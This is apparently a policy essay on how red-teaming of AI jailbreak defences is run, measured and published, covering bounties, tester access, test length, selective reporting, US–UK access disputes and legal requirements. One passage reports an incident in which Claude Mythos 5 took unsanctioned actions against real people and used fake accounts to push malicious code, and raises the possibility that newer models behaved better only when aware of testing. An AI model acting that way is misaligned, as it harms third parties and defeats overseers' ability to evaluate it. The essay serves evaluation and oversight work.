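Joint testers receive help that shortens their search, so the time they take to find a jailbreak understates the effort one outside attacker would need. But a small team's results also understate what the public will find after release, because some of the many people who try the system will get lucky or think of something the team missed.

Suppose a team with inside access takes an average of 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak and would take 70 hours without it. The tenfold difference is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement of it. If 1,000 people with the team's skill but no inside access each tried for an hour, they would together find about 14 jailbreaks (1,000 ÷ 70). If they all started at once, the first would appear after about four minutes on average. The same defence could therefore be said to last 7 hours, 70 hours or four minutes, depending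 on whether the attackers have inside access and how many of them there are. The four-minute figure is the most relevant if the first person to succeed publishes the attack.

Account bans would reduce the number of finds from 14. If bans cut the average attempt to 15 minutes, the crowd would work for only 250 hours and make between three and four finds.

Most members of the public are also much less skilled than a specialist team. If they were a hundredth as productive, the 1,000 people would find 0.14 jailbreaks on average, so they would probably find none. Tests of Anthropic's classifiers suggest the difference can be at least this large. The public needed 3,700 hours to find one clear universal jailbreak in February 2025, and FAR.AI needed no more than six hours in May. The systems and subjects differed, and each figure is based on a single find, so the ratio of about 600 is only rough.

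The two biases therefore won't reliably cancel out. A developer could measure the effect of access by randomly assigning similar experts to work with or without live scores and design documents. To estimate what a crowd would find, it would also need to know how many people are likely to attack the product, how skilled they are and how long they keep trying.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each approach

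| | Expert team with inside access | Invited bounty | Public challenge | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release, while the design can change | Before or after release | Before release, if the developer opens a trial version | After release |
| Realism | Low, because testers have inside information and often an exemption from bans | Moderate, with set questions and some feedback | Moderate, with instant grading and no repairs during the test | High, with ordinary access and a risk of bans |
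| Depth | High, because testers can study each layer | Moderate | Limited by the short time | Limited to what the product returns |
| Diversity of testers | Low | High, within the group the developer selects | Highest | Varies from one research team to thousands of competitors |
| Repeatability | Low while the system keeps changing | Moderate if questions and rewards stay the same | High if the developer keeps the version | High for saved prompts, until the product changes |
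| Comparability across developers | Low at present | Low | Low when one developer runs it | High |
| Publication | Usually by the developer or with its agreement | Restricted by confidentiality agreements | Totals published by the developer | Decided by the testers |

Timing is the strongest reason to use expert teams to measure a defence that is not yet released, because they can find a weakness while the developer is still able to redesign the system. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique found after Claude Fable 5's release prompted US export controls. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Earlier testing could have allowed Anthropic to make this repair before customers were using the model.

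Expert teams can also work with more dangerous questions. For its invited bounty, Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous, because successful participants would read them. A classifier may perform differently on the questions that worry the company most, which only a few trusted people can safely test.

A public challenge is better for estimating what a large number of people will find, provided the version being tested doesn't change and participants get no more feedback than a customer would. The two approaches work best in sequence, with experts attacking a prototype, the developer repairing it, and the public then attacking a frozen version. If the public quickly found a kind of attack the experts had missed, that would show the expert testing was too narrow. UK AISI and two private firms had attacked other prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers before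 the 2025 challenge.

Bounties that continue after release also help check monitoring. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants a free copy of its latest model with the live classifiers, and pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. The programme aims partly to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. The company can compare participants' reports with what its systems flagged, but it has no such list of attacks by real criminals.

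Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public learns little from this programme unless Anthropic publishes the data they submit, which the programme's terms allow.

### Could joint red-teaming serve as a benchmark?

A benchmark has to test different developers' systems in the same way. For joint red-teaming, that would mean the same requests, grading, access and working time, with testers of equal skill who knew each system equally well. Each developer would also have to freeze the version under test and report how many legitimate requests it refused. Without the refusal figures, a prototype that rejected 44% of traffic could rank above a product that rejected 0.05%.

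Grading is hard to standardise because Anthropic's pass mark depends on the same model's score without protection. Suppose one company's unprotected model scores 40 out of 100 on a question and another's scores 90. A jailbroken answer that scored 25 would count against the first company, while one that scored 40 would not count against the second, even though it contained more dangerous detail. Comparing developers requires a fixed standard based on what would help an attacker.

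Current tests meet these conditions unevenly.

| Condition | Anthropic's successive classifier bounties | Joint tests of OpenAI's 2026 flagships | FAR.AI's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Open to returning and new participants | Different teams for different models | Same team |
| Requests | Half replaced partway through | Partly supplied by OpenAI, partly by testers | Same 360 for every model |
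| Grading | Relative to an unprotected model | Criteria varied | Same automated graders |
| Access | Practice questions and rubrics added later | Varied | Ordinary programming interface |
| Effort | 198,000 to 695,000 queries | Mostly unpublished | Same pool of 1,500 attacks |

Anthropic's bounties come closest to a consistent joint test, but they cover only one company. UK AISI's timings in biology differed tenfold between two developers, but the institute has not published what access and preparation the testers had, so readers can't tell how much of the gap came from the defences.

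FAR.AI's leaderboard holds far more factors constant, and one of its results supports cheap standard tests, at least for weaker systems. Timm and colleagues compared attacks assembled at random with attacks chosen by an expert, across five subjects and the two models that failed. The expert's attacks succeeded more often, but the weak points ranked almost identically under both sets (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Testers may therefore not need inside access to find the weakest points of a weak defence.

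Joint testing could help separate the strongest systems, which can't be separated using FAR.AI's attacks, but testers would need to find jailbreaks many times. If search times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, about four independent finds per system would usually be enough to detect a tenfold difference in average time, while a twofold difference would take more than 30. Independent finds would have to come from different teams, and only five outside teams tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for OpenAI. A realistic joint benchmark could therefore detect large gaps between developers but not small ones.

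Testers could reduce the effect of learning by having half the teams start with one company's system and half with the other's, so that what they learned from the first system wouldn't always favour the same company. Each developer would have to supply equivalent documents and signals at the same time, which might require one company to delay a release or reveal more than it normally does.

Testers could instead reuse saved attacks, which would take less work. They can apply each of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used, some of them from Anthropic's bounty, to a new question by filling in a template. They could run such a collection on every company's next prototype. But attacks developed against Anthropic's classifiers would tend to make Anthropic look worse before it repairs its defences and better afterwards. A fair collection would need similar numbers of attacks from each company's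 testers, including some that no developer had seen.

Developers would also need to agree on which failures matter most. OpenAI is working on a shared rating system for jailbreaks, and in 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework it had been developing with partners.

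## Can the results be trusted when the developer controls the test?

Readers could use a shared severity scale to judge how serious a reported jailbreak was, but the developer would still control much of what determines whether testers find one. It decides whether to allow a test, when to hold it, which version to supply and how long the testers get. It often also writes the prohibited requests and publishes the findings. A company can use these choices to make a weak defence look strong without misreporting anything.

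### Whether to test, and with whom

Developers' safety policies leave them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

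These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company that does more than it promises would still score badly. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. A policy that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%, so competitors have already made many of the missing commitments.

Developers can object that outside tests take up staff time and expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept both points and add that the employees who know how to give outsiders access safely may be too busy to do it. They suggest following common standards, to shorten negotiations, and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. If a developer lists its outside testers for every release, readers can also notice more easily when one is missing. OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included no jailbreak testing by UK AISI.

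The choice of testers creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI hires private firms to attack its safeguards and prefers ones it has worked with before, so these firms have a reason to stay on good terms with it. This probably affects how they judge jailbreaks more than how hard they look for them. Before a launch, the developer wants to hear about every weakness it can still fix, and a firm that finds nothing looks like poor value. The incentives change when the two sides discuss how severe a finding was or whether a fix was good enough, because the answers may be published. A firm that wants another contract could give way on these questions even if it reports every jailbreak it finds.

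### The version, the requests and the time

Developers keep changing their safeguards, so a result from a prototype can make the released defence look worse than it is, while one from the launch candidate can make it look better if the developer later loosens a filter that annoys customers. Developers reply that they test early so that they can change the system, which is reasonable as long as they say which version each result describes. SecureBio checked OpenAI's repair to GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, but a configuration fault kept UK AISI from doing the same with GPT-5.5.

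When the developer supplies the prohibited requests, the test reflects the developer's actual rules, but the safeguards may have been trained on similar requests. Testers can check for this by adding their own. When SecureBio used its own set on GPT-6 Astra, the model compared less favourably with its predecessor than it did on OpenAI's prompts.

The length of a test can by itself determine the result. Suppose an expert would need 70 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. The expert would have a 56% chance of finding nothing in one 40-hour week (e^(−40/70)), but only a 10% chance in four weeks. A developer that allowed only one week would therefore get a clean result more often than not, even though the defence would probably fail a four-week test. Some real tests last only a week, including the outside evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

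Delaying a launch by a month for outside testing is expensive and may let a less careful competitor launch first. Developers can avoid much of the delay by starting outside tests on prototypes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Publishing the hours testers spent beside every null result would take almost no effort and would help readers judge how much the result rules out.

### Publishing the results

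Selective publication can mislead readers even when every test was fair. Suppose four teams attack the same defence independently, and each takes 7 hours on average, with search times that follow the exponential pattern used earlier. The slowest of the four will take 14.6 hours on average (7 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)). A company that published only that team's time would be reporting a true figure but making its defence look about twice as strong.

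Fear of helping attackers is a good reason for companies to withhold the attack itself, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many teams took part, how long they worked or how many jailbreaks they found, since none of these would help anyone repeat the attack.

Government testers also withhold information. In December 2026, UK AISI published results for the newest model it had tested, which it called DERWENT, without naming the company that made it, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Leaving out names may persuade companies to take part, but it means customers can't use the results to choose between products.

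### The dispute over British access

During 2026 the US government also began to influence who could test a model. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that promised a "voluntary process" for sharing models with the government 30 days before wider release, and said this process would not become a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the White House was soon asking OpenAI to stagger a release, although the company's executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

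At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only some US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. Britain's Cabinet Office said that UK AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

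On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes Politico's other source as a person familiar with the matter.

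A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies refused to discuss the request with reporters, and the White House did not answer their questions, according to Stan. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies had launched all three on September 22. UK AISI could have bought access after that to test them, like any customer, but it would have lost the internal signals and the ability to test with defence layers switched off, which make joint testing useful.

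Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Stan relays Politico's view that the company appeared to have agreed to the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic mentioned coordination with the government, but no request or order. It had reason to be careful, because earlier in the year the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

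On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and UK AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

UK AISI has since published results for both American companies. It reported on GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, and the next day it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), with findings from its pre-deployment testing of models including a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute had clearly regained early access to at least one company's models. But AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 凤凰网 reports that the safeguards on Mythos 5.2 were also off, so neither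 result shows how well the companies' jailbreak defences work.

Even without a refusal, a rule that puts American testers first could leave others too little time. Thirty days include about 21 working days, so if US officials had sole access to the model for the first two weeks, UK AISI would have about 11 left before release, just over half the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate. The White House had still not published its testing framework when CBS News reported on it in September, so outsiders could not check how long the American reviews take.

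### The case for believing joint results

Developers have published results that embarrass them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round. Readers have good reason to believe a company when it reports a failure it could have kept quiet.

Anthropic also published an unflattering account of its own model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) examined the tests in which AI agents had acted against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI published an independent report at the same time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both reports found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training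 or because they were aware of being tested.

So a tester that depends on a company's cooperation can disagree with it in public, even on a question that affects the company's reputation. The example is weaker evidence about disclosure, because UK AISI had already reported the incident publicly on August 4, and Anthropic could choose only how much to explain.

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may also learn more than those who don't. UK AISI repeatedly succeeded against GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's success was partly due to live feedback that only OpenAI could provide. Outside testers with no conflict of interest can still miss serious weaknesses.

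All of this gives readers much more reason to believe developers when they report that a defence failed than when they report that it held. A developer could report that a weak defence held if the test was short, the requests were familiar or the developer left a failure unpublished.

### What the law requires

Companies' agreements with CAISI and UK AISI are voluntary, and no law discussed here clearly requires a developer to let outsiders try to jailbreak its finished safeguards.

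The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they can do this themselves. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice. Signatories also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or the company searches and finds nobody suitable. They must give those evaluators appropriate access, information and time.

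Under the code, safeguards should also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. But the code doesn't specify how much of the outside work must go to attacking them. A company could have its outside evaluators spend most of their time testing whether the model has dangerous capabilities, with the safeguards switched off.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess their mitigations. The law lets each developer decide how much to use them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Skipping an outside jailbreak test could be one if the developer had committed to testing before every major release, but a violation would be very hard to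 prove if it had committed to testing only "as appropriate". Companies can also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it promised and whether its published results matched its records. That would help expose selective publication, even if the auditor never attempted a jailbreak. But a yearly audit would come too late to affect most launches. OpenAI, for example, released four flagship models between April and November 2026.

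The federal government has focused on what happens after something goes wrong. Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A jailbreak that testers find before release might not count as an incident.

### Paying testers from another source

If a government, a charity or an industry fund paid private testers, they would no longer have to fear losing a contract, but they would still fear losing access, which may be the more serious problem. The British government funds UK AISI, so the institute doesn't depend on developers for income, yet it still did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

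A fund would help more if it also chose the testers. It could assign them at random from a list of qualified teams, so that no team's next job depended on pleasing the company it was testing. But OpenAI's regular firms already know its policies and past weaknesses, and a newly assigned team would spend part of a short test learning them. Pairing a regular firm with a randomly assigned team would keep some of that knowledge and show whether the regular firm tended to judge the same findings more leniently.

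Governments that fund testing have their own interests. Britain wants research partnerships with the companies whose models UK AISI tests, and the United States has treated early access to models as a national advantage. A fund with several contributors would be harder for any one of them to steer.

### A right to publish

Before they start, testers could insist on the right to publish their conclusions after a fixed delay. The developer could correct factual errors and remove working attacks, but it couldn't block publication. This would address developers' strongest objection to publication, because they would have time to fix the weaknesses and the attack methods would stay secret.

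However, a tester who hopes to work with the company again may choose not to use the right. A public register would let readers see when a test was planned but no result followed. Testers would enter each test before starting it, with the planned hours and the source of the requests. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. UK AISI already writes similar plans before its tests. It could enter unreleased models under the code names it uses internally, so that competitors wouldn't learn about a launch.

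Safe harbours for unaffiliated researchers would also help, because a company is more likely to publish a weakness if outsiders could find and announce it themselves.

### Minimum access and time

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets "minimum operating conditions". According to Charnock and colleagues, these include enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, which is almost as vague as the "appropriate" access in the EU's code. A minimum for tests of jailbreak defences would be easier to check if it listed specific items, such as live classifier decisions, an exemption from bans and the ability to switch off each layer of defence. Readers could then compare the list with what the testers say they received.

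Time is simpler to specify, but a fixed minimum would put a heavy load on the few skilled teams. Testing each of OpenAI's four flagships for 20 working days would have taken a team 80 of the roughly 150 working days between the first and last launches, before it tested any other company's models. Testers would need more staff, or regulators would have to require the full period only for releases with major changes to the model or its safeguards. Companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to offer. OpenAI gave UK AISI about three months in 2025, and a four-week rule could make that less likely to happen again.

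### Confirming the tested version

An auditor could check that the tested version is the released one without new funding or laws. During testing, the developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the monitors' policy text and the classifier settings. This is a short code that changes if anything in those files changes, and the developer could share it without revealing their contents. The auditor could later compare it with the fingerprint of the system that customers use.

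Testers could also check from the outside by saving some prompts from the final round and sending them again after launch. If the released system treats 5% of such prompts differently, a random set of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways, testers would do better to compare the classifiers' decisions or send each prompt several times. A few differences would be a reason to ask the developer what had changed, though the cause might be harmless, such as a late repair.

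Either check describes the system on one day, and developers update their monitors after launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, in which the developer keeps the tested version available after newer ones replace it. Other teams could then repeat the test, and the developer would find it harder to publish only its best runs. Developers would have to pay to keep old systems running and restrict access to approved testers, because some of those systems would have weaknesses that the current version does not.
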